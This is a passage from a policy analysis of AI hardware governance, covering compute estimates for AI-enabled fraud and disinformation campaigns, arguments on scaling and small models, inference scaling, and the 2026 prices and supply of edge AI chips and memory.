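| Disinformation | About 13,000 automated accounts that posted some 65,000 tweets around the Brexit vote | 50,000 to 100,000 short posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Targeted phishing | Fake e-mails that cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 e-mails | 15 to 30 days |
| Voice cloning | Phone calls that imitate a relative in trouble | One spoken reply to the victim | 1 to 2 seconds |
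| Deepfakes | DeepNude, a 2019 app that made fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |

Puri ran small text, image and speech models on a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, and recorded how many operations and how much memory traffic each post, picture or second of speech took. Puri added these up for a whole campaign and divided by the time allowed to get the speed a chip needs. The simulation repeated this calculation many times, drawing inputs such as post length and model size (2 to 30 billion parameters) at random from set ranges, and Puri kept the middle 95% of the results. Puri then made the upper limit ten times higher to cover work the simulation left out, such as researching the victims, and the lower limit ten times lower to allow for more efficient software.

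For every campaign, much of the resulting range fits within one V100 or one M2 Ultra, which Apple sells in desktop computers. Neither chip needs a licence under the AI-chip rules. The M2 Ultra has a total processing performance of about 870, below the lowest control threshold of 1,600. The V100 reaches up to about 2,000, but because the chip is large, its performance density of about 2.5 is too low for either controlled group. Some ranges extend beyond what a single chip can provide, but ten V100s exceed the upper estimate for every campaign. Puri found that ten used ones would cost a few thousand dollars on eBay.

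The result for text is easy to check. At 100 tokens each, the disinformation campaign's 65,000 posts would total 6.5 million tokens. Generating them over two weeks would require between five and six tokens a second, a rate that a recent phone can reach with a small model. An RTX 5090 generating 110 tokens a second would finish in about 16 hours.

#### What the simulation leaves open

Puri assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough to deceive people, and says that nobody has fully proved it. Puri's evidence is indirect. In the experiments cited, people recognised fake faces and voices from very small models only about 60% of the time, and a model with 7 billion parameters wrote political messages as persuasive as those of many larger models. For phishing, Puri relies on a test of Claude 3.5, a large closed model, and adds that small open models have since overtaken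 it in users' rankings, but those rankings don't measure skill at phishing. The assumption seems more plausible now, because Qwen 3.8 27B falls under the size limit and is far better than anything on the 2025 leaderboard.

A more serious limitation is that the original campaigns didn't need language models. The 2015 Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts were both run without them. The hard parts were getting into company e-mail, which Puri assumes the attacker has already done, and running thousands of accounts without being noticed. Matching the volume of the Brexit campaign also doesn't show that a copy would change anyone's vote. The study is good evidence that chip controls can't stop this sort of deception, but it gives little idea of how much more deception AI that needs little compute will cause.

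Puri's result also can't be extended to harms that take more skill. The UK's AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated network attack, about 15 times as many as the entire disinformation campaign used. The small models available to Puri would have failed at that attack however long they ran.

The voice-cloning simulation covers a single conversation, so a gang that wanted to hold 1,000 conversations at once would need far more hardware. Puri answers this sort of objection by distinguishing scale from impact, since a modest campaign may sway an election and one designed pathogen could kill many people. But Puri accepts that metering compute would help against threats that become more severe as they grow, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance. Drone swarms are a poor example, because each drone can carry its own cheap processor and the swarm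 doesn't need a large cluster.

#### Why a lower threshold would not help

If current rules let these campaigns through, a government might consider tightening them. Puri tested this idea by estimating the computation needed for five ordinary jobs, and reports that each needs more than any of the campaigns. The table gives Puri's estimates for the jobs. Its last two rows apply the usual rule of two operations per parameter per token to Puri's ranges for the text campaigns.

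| Work | Trillion operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing one day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening one day's e-mail for 1,000 employees | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1 million to 10 million |
| Phishing campaign | 1,000 to 750,000 |
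| Disinformation campaign | 10,000 to 600,000 |

On these numbers, Puri's claim is too strong. The call centre and the e-mail filter need less computation than either text campaign, and the driving and protein estimates overlap with both. Part of the discrepancy comes from an error in the e-mail estimate. A thousand employees each receiving 100 e-mails of 100 tokens would receive 10 million tokens in total, but Puri gives 800,000. Correcting the error raises the e-mail filter's requirement to about 10,000 trillion operations, about the same as the smallest disinformation campaign.

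The policy conclusion still holds. A compute limit can't separate harmful work from ordinary work, because they use similar amounts of compute. A limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop a laboratory from predicting protein structures and a company from training a recommendation engine.

### Diminishing returns and the "meek models" argument

Puri's campaigns need only a fixed, modest ability. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) make the bolder claim that small developers' models will eventually come close to the best of the day. A "meek" model is one trained or run on a small budget. Their argument depends on diminishing returns, where each increase in compute improves a model less than the last.

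They measure a model by its loss, which reflects how badly it predicts text. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then take the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that gave it 20% would have 1.6, so lower is better. From earlier experiments they take this relation between loss and training compute:

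loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

C is the number of operations in training. No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7, because human writing is never fully predictable. Each doubling of C removes about a tenth of the remaining loss above 1.7, so the first doublings lower the loss much more than the later ones.

The model also assumes that hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, so a fixed budget buys 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. Large developers get the same improvements and raise their spending about 3.6-fold a year, so their effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

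Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 operations. One spends $1,000 on every training run, while the other keeps raising its budget. The formula gives these results.

| Year | Large developer's budget | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.185 |
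| 10 | $340 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.088 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.735 | 1.702 | 0.034 |

The gap is widest after about 3.3 years, when the large developer's model gives the right token, on average, about 22% more probability than the small developer's does. After 15 years the difference is 3%, although the large developer is then spending 200 million times as much. The gap narrows because both models' losses are approaching the same minimum, and the small developer's model has more room left to improve.

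Gundlach and colleagues also model people who only run models that others have developed. They assume that the cost of running a given model falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. Since a model ten times larger usually takes about 100 times as much compute to train, the gap between the models these users can run and the best models closes much faster than the training gap. Eventually the users can afford to run the best model.

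They acknowledge that the gap takes about ten years to peak when they use different published scaling laws. They also acknowledge that their data on real models with 7 billion parameters are inconclusive and, if anything, suggest that the gap in test scores is constant or growing. They expect the advantage of large developers to last longer on tasks with many steps. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 95%, the first completes a 50-step task 60% of the time and the second only 8%.

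How small a gap must be before it stops mattering is also debatable. One of their formulas gives the number of tokens an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts text better. That number is about 13 at the widest gap and still only about 80, or a short paragraph, in year 15.

### Testing the argument against 2026

Gundlach and colleagues start their $1,000 example in 2017, so the largest developers' lead should have fallen to roughly half its peak by 2026. The developers' yearly gains should also be shrinking, because in the formula the remaining loss falls by about a third each year.

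The evidence from OpenAI suggests the opposite. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, published the loss of its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He measured the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

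This is a problem for the forecast, but it doesn't refute diminishing returns, because the formula relates loss to compute, while OpenAI's chart plots loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomes the data but would like to see the same chart with training compute on the x-axis, which a proper test would need.

In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) suggests that the sudden fall happened because OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall was a delayed jump and may not last. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes little difference in pretraining in the data between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and this fits gw's account. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher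 Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

Faster progress by leading developers doesn't necessarily widen their lead over small ones. In the model, everyone benefits from better algorithms, so an improvement that spreads quickly also helps small developers. The gap would widen if only OpenAI had the method, or if the method helped only on an enormous cluster. It isn't clear from public data which of these happened. The best open-weight models, counting those of any size, are only months behind the best closed ones, so the methods probably do spread. But the developers of those models also have large clusters, so the methods may still depend on having one.

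#### Small differences in loss can matter a great deal

A narrow gap in loss is reassuring only if it means a narrow gap in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives the loss of GPT-3.5 as about 0.99 and GPT-4 as about 0.91. The 0.08 difference is slightly smaller than the gap the formula predicts after ten years of convergence. The comparison is loose because the two numbers come from different kinds of text, but most people who used both models would not have called them equivalent. OpenAI also says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

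Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Gundlach and colleagues had already said they were unsure whether their model applies once AI systems learn from their own attempts instead of from human text.

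Reinforcement learning has driven most of the progress in AI capabilities since late 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year. Google's Gemma series roughly shows how small models have kept up. All three models in the table can run on a single gaming graphics card if their weights are quantized.

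| Date | Small open-weight model | Score | Best model at the time | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 27B | 122 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 8 |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 27B | 131 | OpenAI o1 | 143 | 12 |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 142 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 159 | 16 |

Gemma is not always the best small model. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scored 145 in April 2026, which narrows the last gap to 14 points. If Qwen 3.8 27B was about as good as the much larger GLM-5.2, the gap was about 10 points in August. Each score also has a margin of error of several points. But none of these figures shows the gap closing, and it has most likely grown since 2024.

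Google trained the Gemma models, so the table doesn't show what a person with $1,000 could train. It is relevant to the other half of the argument, that the gap would close fastest for people who run models on a fixed budget. A small model that stays six to twelve months behind the frontier will trail by more points when the frontier moves faster, which seems to be what happened.

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim that any particular level of AI ability becomes cheap, but the stronger claim that money stops buying a lead has so far been wrong.

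### Spending compute on answers instead of training

Part of the gain since 2024 came from letting models work longer on each problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) examines what it would mean for regulation if most additional compute went into inference. At the time, press reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing the leading laboratories only modest gains. OpenAI's o1, meanwhile, did better the longer it reasoned.

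#### Training thresholds become less reliable

Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two uses of compute, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

Suppose a model was trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. If its user gives it 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the normal amount of inference, the rule implies that it would perform about as well as a model trained with 10^(24 + 2.8) = 10^26.8 operations, well above both the European threshold and the old American one.

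A regulator could also count inference, but this would change the rule's purpose. A training threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, whereas the same model could fall above or below a combined threshold from one day to the next, depending on how people used it. Ord considers a lower threshold for models that have learned to reason at length, but acknowledges that it would be more complicated and less clear.

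The rule of thumb has limits because many methods for using extra inference stop helping after a while, and the gains are largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Extra reasoning probably does little to improve a disinformation post. Ord expected laboratories to keep increasing the amount of inference compute that models can use productively, and cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, a small reasoning model.

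#### The best performance needs many chips

The same shift also helps hardware governance. When a developer puts all the compute into pretraining, anyone who downloads the weights benefits without having to supply that compute. But if much of a model's ability comes from long reasoning, anyone who downloads it needs chips to run that reasoning on every problem. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become both less useful and less dangerous, and that stealing a closed model's weights would be worth less. Users with more money would also get better answers.

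How much protection this gives depends on the number of problems. Ord approximates the total compute that an AI system uses over its life as:

total compute = N × D + post-training + d × N × I

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training data, d the number of questions people ask and I the number of tokens in each answer. For a model like GPT-4, Ord suggests 10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. With those values, answering questions has used as much compute as pretraining after 10 billion questions. A company with hundreds of millions of users passes that point quickly, and multiplying I by 100 would multiply most of its compute use by 100. For someone asking a single question, the compute used to answer it is tiny compared with pretraining.

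An RTX 5090 generating 110 tokens a second takes about 9 seconds to produce a 1,000-token answer, 15 minutes to produce 100 times as many tokens, and 25 hours to produce 10,000 times as many. One person at home could therefore reach the scale in Ord's example for about one question a day, if the model could make good use of so much reasoning. Producing 1,000 such answers a day would take about 1,000 cards.

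Ord warns that the shift to inference would also make it harder for governments to track frontier models by watching the largest data centres. Training works best in one place, but a company can spread inference over many buildings, so a government would have to count chips across many sites instead.

#### How much of this has happened

Evidence for Ord's premise has grown. When researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens, it could handle hacking tasks more than three times as long. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time developers began to scale inference and reinforcement learning. The pace did not change on the fourth, which allows only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. This suggests that some of the speed-up came from giving models more resources for each problem, though Epoch points out that several things changed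 at once.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes the size of the effect. Pretraining has also not stalled, though Ord thought it might, since OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026 than at any time since GPT-3.5. Inference has become a second way to improve models, alongside pretraining.

Ord also described how the protection could weaken. A laboratory can use a lot of compute on inference during training, then teach a new model to give the improved answers directly. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, learned this way. It searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, trained its network to predict the result of the search, and then searched again with the better network. The finished program had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best humans, and its network alone still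 reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

If language models respond similarly, a laboratory could do the reasoning once and publish the weights of a model that needs much less of it. Ord was unsure whether this would work. The strong results of recent small models suggest that it does to some extent, though their developers could also have achieved them by other methods.

### Cheaper AI spreads while the leaders stay ahead

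In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the two trends in this debate, wider access and a continuing lead, have a common cause. Their model reduces to one line:

performance = f(g(money))

Here g turns money into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, and f turns operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Together they make up compute efficiency, as the paper defines it. When compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). The paper's example of the access effect is a standard image-recognition test, on which reaching 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

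Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. As efficiency rises, the developer with the largest budget reaches that level first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest developer has moved on to abilities nobody else has. A government that watches the few largest developers will therefore usually see a new danger before it spreads and have time to prepare.

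The length of that interval depends on the rate of progress. If effective compute per dollar grows 3.9-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level in 1.7 years, and one with a thousandth in about five. The measured lags are much shorter, well under a year for the best open-weight models, mainly because hardly anyone who runs a small model has trained it. Pilz and colleagues identify this as the exception to their account, since a developer who publishes weights removes the cost of training for everyone else. A rule about who may train large models gives years of warning only if the large developers keep their weights private.

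Large developers have raised their spending much faster than others and now publish less about their methods, and both tend to widen their lead. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling, though. Once a model recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, a better model is of no practical use, so everyone else can catch up. Pilz and colleagues give face recognition as another example, with error rates already down to about one in a thousand on one dataset.

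The meek models argument can be right for some tasks and wrong for others, depending on whether performance on the task has a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues assume that loss on predicting human text has a floor, and convergence follows from that assumption. Mathematical research and hacking have no obvious ceiling, or at least not one that current models are near. Spotting a vehicle in camera images probably has one, and a model that does it well enough may already fit on a cheap board.

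Pilz and colleagues hope that the leaders' stronger models will help defend against the weaker ones, for example by finding software flaws first. They doubt that this would work in biology, where designing something toxic may be easier than finding a cure. They also accept that some dangerous abilities may first appear in specialised models that need little compute. The original AlphaFold, a specialised model, took about a thousandth of the training computation of GPT-3.

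### Which aims each study bears on

Pilz and colleagues give the strongest reason to keep overseeing the developers with the largest training runs, which is that new dangers usually appear there first. Ord's argument weakens the case for using a training-compute threshold to choose whom to oversee, because a model below the threshold can perform like one above it. It also adds a reason to look inside the laboratories. European rules apply when a developer releases a model, so by Ord's account a company could keep improving one in private without outsiders knowing.

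If the meek models argument is right, denying rivals computing power would be pointless in the long run, since a rival with few chips would end up with nearly equal models. The results of 2026 don't support that forecast. Ord's argument favours denial, because a country short of chips could copy a model's weights and still be unable to run enough long reasoning for its army, companies and researchers.

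Puri's study applies almost entirely to the aim of preventing misuse by individuals and small groups. It shows that chip controls can do very little against fraud and propaganda. For harms that take more skill, such as serious hacking, the studies suggest that chip controls would delay misuse for a period that depends mostly on whether developers publish their models' weights.

None of the four studies directly tests efforts to keep AI out of weapons and surveillance devices. Their most relevant idea is that of a performance ceiling. If a drone needs only to recognise a vehicle, owning a stronger model elsewhere gives little advantage, and data centre size hardly affects the outcome.

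## Market evidence on how chips and sensors became cheap

A small model is enough for a drone that only has to recognise a vehicle, but the case against hardware governance also depends on the parts that run the model being cheap and easy to buy. Cameras, motion sensors and small processors have been both for years. Memory was too until late 2025, when AI data centres began buying so much of the supply that prices rose several-fold.

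### How a part becomes a commodity

An electronic part is a commodity when buyers can swap one maker's version for another's and don't need to identify themselves. Shared interfaces make the swap possible. Memory makers follow specifications from the industry body JEDEC, so modules from Samsung and Micron fit the same slot. Most satellite receivers report their position in the same plain text format, which dates from marine electronics of the 1980s. Once an interface is standard, large customers can insist on a second supplier. In the early 1980s, IBM required Intel to let other firms, including AMD, make the processor for its personal computer.

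Volume then lowers the price:

cost per unit = design and tooling cost ÷ units made + cost of making one more

If a chip costs $20 million to design and $2 to make, each one costs $202 when the maker sells 100,000 and $2.20 when it sells 100 million. Production also gets cheaper with practice. For memory chips, economists have estimated that the production cost falls by about 20% each time total output doubles, so a thousandfold rise in output cuts the production cost to roughly a tenth.

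The last step is resale. Makers sell reels of thousands of parts to distributors, who sell to smaller distributors, workshops and online shops. An H100 is expensive enough to justify a contract and a record of the buyer, but registering the buyer of a $2 sensor would probably cost more than the sensor.

### Parts that phone buyers paid for

A small drone has to sense its own tilt hundreds of times a second to stay in the air. Aircraft gyroscopes that do this can cost thousands of dollars. Carmakers created the first mass market for cheaper motion sensors, etched in silicon, when they used them to trigger airbags in the 1990s. Phones then multiplied the volume. The first iPhone in 2007 had an accelerometer to rotate the screen, and the iPhone 4 in 2010 added a gyroscope. Analysts who took the iPhone 4 apart estimated that the accelerometer cost Apple 65 cents and the gyroscope $2.60. Within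 a few years, hobbyists were building drone flight controllers around a single chip that combined both sensors and cost a few dollars.

Satellite receivers also became much cheaper. The Magellan NAV 1000, an early handheld GPS receiver, cost about $3,000 in 1989. American rules later required mobile networks to locate emergency callers, which gave phone makers a reason to build in receivers. A hobbyist can now buy a receiver board for around $10.

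Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, kept the price of its camera board at $25 while improving the sensor. The first board, sold in 2013, had a 5-megapixel sensor from OmniVision, and the 2016 version had an 8-megapixel sensor from Sony. Most owners could use either board.

Drone makers paid almost none of the cost of developing the chips and sensors they use, because these parts were developed mainly for phones. A government that wanted to restrict them at the source would therefore have to restrict phones.

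Some of the sensors now run AI models themselves. *Wire-Level Interrupt-to-Decision Latency of On-Sensor MLC versus Host Inference* (2026) describes machine learning as a standard feature of motion sensors, with versions from STMicroelectronics, Bosch and Analog Devices. The STMicroelectronics chip runs small decision trees, which are far simpler than the neural networks in a camera, and sends only the result to the main processor.

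### Shenzhen's market in copied and reused parts

Much of the world's trade in small electronic parts passes through Huaqiangbei, a district of Shenzhen in southern China where thousands of stallholders sell components. A customer can buy one chip or a reel of thousands.

Copying in Shenzhen grew out of the phone business. In the 2000s the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek began selling phone processors together with nearly finished circuit designs and software, so a workshop with a few engineers could produce a phone. Engineers shared the designs and altered them. In 2013 the American hardware engineer Andrew Huang bought a working phone in Shenzhen for $12, without a carrier contract.

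The rest of the trade is in reused chips. Workers heat discarded circuit boards until the solder melts, pick off the chips, clean them and resell them, sometimes falsely marked as newer or better parts.

Chip makers have found copying hard to stop. In 2014 the Scottish company FTDI, whose chips connect devices to USB ports, released a Windows driver that changed the identity number in copied chips so that they stopped working. Many owners didn't know they had bought copies. They complained, and FTDI withdrew the driver within days. A regulator who wanted to disable unlicensed chips remotely would also have to deal with owners who had bought them unknowingly.

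Chinese firms also sell legal substitutes. GigaDevice and Artery make microcontrollers (small processors that run one device) similar enough to STMicroelectronics' popular STM32 that engineers can adapt software written for the STM32 with modest changes. After the chip shortage of 2021 made STM32 parts scarce, several makers of drone flight controllers adopted Artery's chips.

Manufacturers can copy small chips using old production lines. A stallholder can resell an H100, but copying one would require a factory like the one that made the original.

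### AI hardware for devices in 2026

The table compares current edge hardware with an H100. Chipmakers label manufacturing generations in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer generations that fit more circuitry into the same space. Speeds are in trillions of 8-bit operations per second.

| Product | Maker and generation | Speed | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro, phone processor | Apple design, made by TSMC, 3 nm | 35 | 8 GB | In a phone that cost $999 at launch in 2023 |
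| Intel Core Ultra 9 288V, laptop processor | Intel design, main part made by TSMC, 3 nm | 120 | 32 GB | In laptops that cost well over $1,000 |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super kit | Nvidia design, made by Samsung, 8 nm | 67 | 8 GB | $399 |
| Small computer with Rockchip RK3588 | Rockchip design, 8 nm | 6 | 4 GB (up to 32 GB on other boards) | $261 |
| Rockchip RK1828 add-on module | Rockchip design, 20 nm | 20 | 5 GB | $249 |
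| Raspberry Pi AI Camera with Sony IMX500 | Sony, 22 nm | 0.08 | 0.008 GB | $70 |
| Nvidia H100, for comparison | Nvidia design, made by TSMC, 4 nm | 1,980 | 80 GB | Tens of thousands of dollars |

Nvidia's speed figure for the Jetson includes the gain from skipping zeros, and without that gain the speed is about half as high. The price of the RK3588 computer comes from SpecPicks' *TC&TP Rockchip RK3588 Edge Computing Box*, which tracked an Amazon listing in April, so the price is only a rough guide.

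#### Rockchip's boards

Rockchip is a Chinese company that designs processors for televisions, tablets and industrial equipment. Many firms build boards around its RK3588 processor. In June 2026 alone, Briguglio (2026) submitted Linux support for a Youyeetoo board and Gandhi (2026) for a Vicharak board. Some equipment lets the buyer choose between Rockchip and Nvidia. CNX Software's *Rockchip RK1820/RK1828 SO-DIMM and M.2 LLM/VLM AI accelerator modules, devkits, and benchmarks* (2025) describes a base board that had earlier come with either an RK3588 module or an Nvidia Jetson.

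Nvidia's own sales are almost as dispersed. When Nvidia (2026) announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, due in the first half of 2027, it named 22 partners that build boards, systems and software around Jetson. Several are based in Shenzhen.

The RK1828 is the most interesting of the Rockchip products for a regulator. DFRobot's *Rockchip RK1828 AI Acceleration Module for Edge AI* lists its memory bandwidth as one terabyte a second, about ten times that of the Jetson Orin Nano Super and more than half that of Nvidia's top gaming card. A model small enough to fit in its 5 GB of memory could therefore run very quickly. According to Geniatech, which sells hardware based on the chip, Rockchip reaches this bandwidth on a 20 nm process by stacking the memory. If that is right, a chip made on a process that phone makers left behind around 2015 can run a small language model faster than a much newer chip.

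#### A camera with a processor inside

In Sony's IMX500, one layer of silicon captures the picture, and a second layer beneath it holds a processor and memory for an AI model. Sony (2020) announced it as the first image sensor of its kind. The sensor can send out a short description, such as the position of each person in view, without sending the picture. Owners can choose which models to load.

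The model and its intermediate results have to fit in 8 MB. *From Enterprise to Makers*, a presentation by a Sony product manager (Servi, 2025), puts the practical limit at about 3 to 10 million parameters. Models of that size are thousands of times smaller than a model for a gaming card, but they can detect objects in 10 to 30 milliseconds. The AI processing typically adds less than a tenth of a watt.

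*Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (Capogrosso, Bonazzi and Magno, 2026) compared the IMX500 with two other low-power chips on the same task, outlining objects in a picture. The IMX500 took 14.3 milliseconds. A microcontroller from STMicroelectronics with a much higher peak speed took 13.7 milliseconds but used about 60 times as much energy. The test used one small model, and a larger one would not have fit on the IMX500.

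Sony priced samples of its bare IMX500 sensor at 10,000 yen in 2020, then about $93. Raspberry Pi now sells a complete camera with the same sensor for $70. Sample prices usually exceed bulk prices, so the comparison exaggerates the fall, but the $70 also covers a lens and a circuit board. The IMX500 would score about 0.6 on the performance measure used in US export controls, which start at 1,600 for data-centre chips.

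Sony's competitors also make smart sensors. Capogrosso and colleagues mention sensors from Samsung and one from OmniVision that detects faces on less than 5 milliwatts. They also list 28 AI processors and designs that draw under 2 watts, from about 20 companies and laboratories, although some are research prototypes that are not for sale.

### Why older production lines have more suppliers

The number of companies that can make a chip depends mostly on its generation. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. For older generations, factories can also buy machines from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, or buy them second-hand.

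Around 2001, more than 20 companies could make the most advanced logic chips. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can, partly because a new leading factory costs $20 billion or more. Most of the others kept their old factories running. They have largely recovered the cost of building those factories, so they can profit from chips that sell for a dollar.

The figures in the table are approximate.

| | Data-centre AI chips | Phone and laptop processors | Camera sensors and microcontrollers |
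|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | Nvidia, far ahead of a few others | About ten large ones | Dozens |
| Factory owners | Mostly TSMC | Mostly TSMC, also Samsung and Intel | More than ten companies in Asia, Europe and the United States |
| Makers of the key printing machines | ASML | ASML | ASML, Nikon, Canon |
| Units a year | 10 to 20 million | Over a billion | Several billion sensors and tens of billions of microcontrollers |

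A phone processor is a commodity to the phone's buyer, but it depends on the same factories and machines as an H100. A government could in principle impose a requirement on phone chips through TSMC. It could not do the same for microcontrollers, because Chinese factories make them in large numbers.

The Jetson Orin and the RK3588 fall in between. Few companies outside China can make 8 nm chips, and the American foundry rule covers Chinese designers who need one of those companies. The rule applies to generations of roughly 16 nm and below, so it would not cover a 20 nm chip like the RK1828 or a 22 nm camera sensor.

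### The 2026 memory shortage

DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers, has standard interfaces and sells in huge volumes to anonymous buyers, and for decades its price fell like a commodity's.

| Date | Approximate retail price per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| 1990 | $100,000 |
| 2000 | $1,000 |
| 2010 | $15 |
| 2020 | $3 to $4 |
| September 2025 | $3 |
| August 2026 | $12 |

The manager of a Hong Kong computer shop told AFP, in *AI keeps consumer prices high in 'RAMaggedon' chip crunch* (2026), that 16 GB of memory used to cost 300 to 400 Hong Kong dollars and had reached 1,500. Memory there cost about what it did in 2010. American listings show a similar rise. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026) found in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* that the average price of a 32 GB kit of current memory rose by 363% in the year to September 2026.

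The progress had slowed well before that. The price fell a hundredfold in the 1990s but only about fourfold in the 2010s.

DRAM lacks the many makers typical of a commodity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of it. They have moved production lines to server memory and to the stacked, high-bandwidth memory used beside data-centre AI chips, because AI firms pay more. *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), by TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that follows the memory market, estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending this year and 68% next year, while their total capital spending grows by half. On those figures, their spending on memory would more than double in a year, though much of the increase would come from higher prices.

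#### How far the shortage reached edge hardware

Prices rose most for the devices with the most memory.

| Product | Earlier price | Latest price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, 1 GB | $45 | $45 | 0% |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 2 GB | $50 | $77.50 | 55% |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 16 GB | $120 | $385 | 221% |
| Jetson Orin Nano Super kit, 8 GB | $249 | $399 | 60% |
| Jetson AGX Orin kit, 64 GB | $1,999 | $3,499 | 75% |

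Eben Upton, the head of Raspberry Pi, announced the company's price increases in October and November and blamed the cost of memory (Upton, 2026, *Price increases for 2GB Raspberry Pi 4 and Raspberry Pi 5*; Upton, 2026, *Price rises for some 16GB Raspberry Pi products*). Nvidia gave no reason for the Jetson increases listed in Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. But for 17 of the 19 products on that list, the price rose by $15 to $35 per gigabyte of memory on the board, which is strong circumstantial evidence that memory was the cause.

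CNX Software's *NVIDIA phases out several Jetson modules due to high LPDDR4 RAM prices* (2026) reports that Nvidia moved up the end-of-life dates of several older Jetson modules, and that some other small boards had quadrupled in price since 2024.

Graphics card prices have also soared, and Hively (2026) calls the outlook gloomy in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. In *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's forecasts, 蘇 (2026) attributes the tight supply to makers winding down the older type of graphics memory and to server memory taking up the advanced production lines that the newer type needs.

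#### How long it may last

Upton calls the shortage "ultimately temporary" and promises to reverse the increases when memory gets cheaper. The forecasts suggest a long wait. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's expected rises for general-purpose DRAM:

- 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026
- 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027
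- 3 to 8% in the second
- 0 to 5% in each of the last two.

Compounding the 2027 figures gives a price 8 to 31% higher at the end of that year than at the start. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Estimates of past rises differ more. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) relays figures of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the second, third and fourth quarters of 2026. The gap may come from different mixes of products, but both series show prices still rising, at a slowing rate.

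Samsung's finance chief told investors that shortages would probably deepen in 2027 and that supply would stay tight through 2028. Samsung benefits if customers believe this, because worried customers sign long contracts. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) quotes industry sources who also expect the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027.

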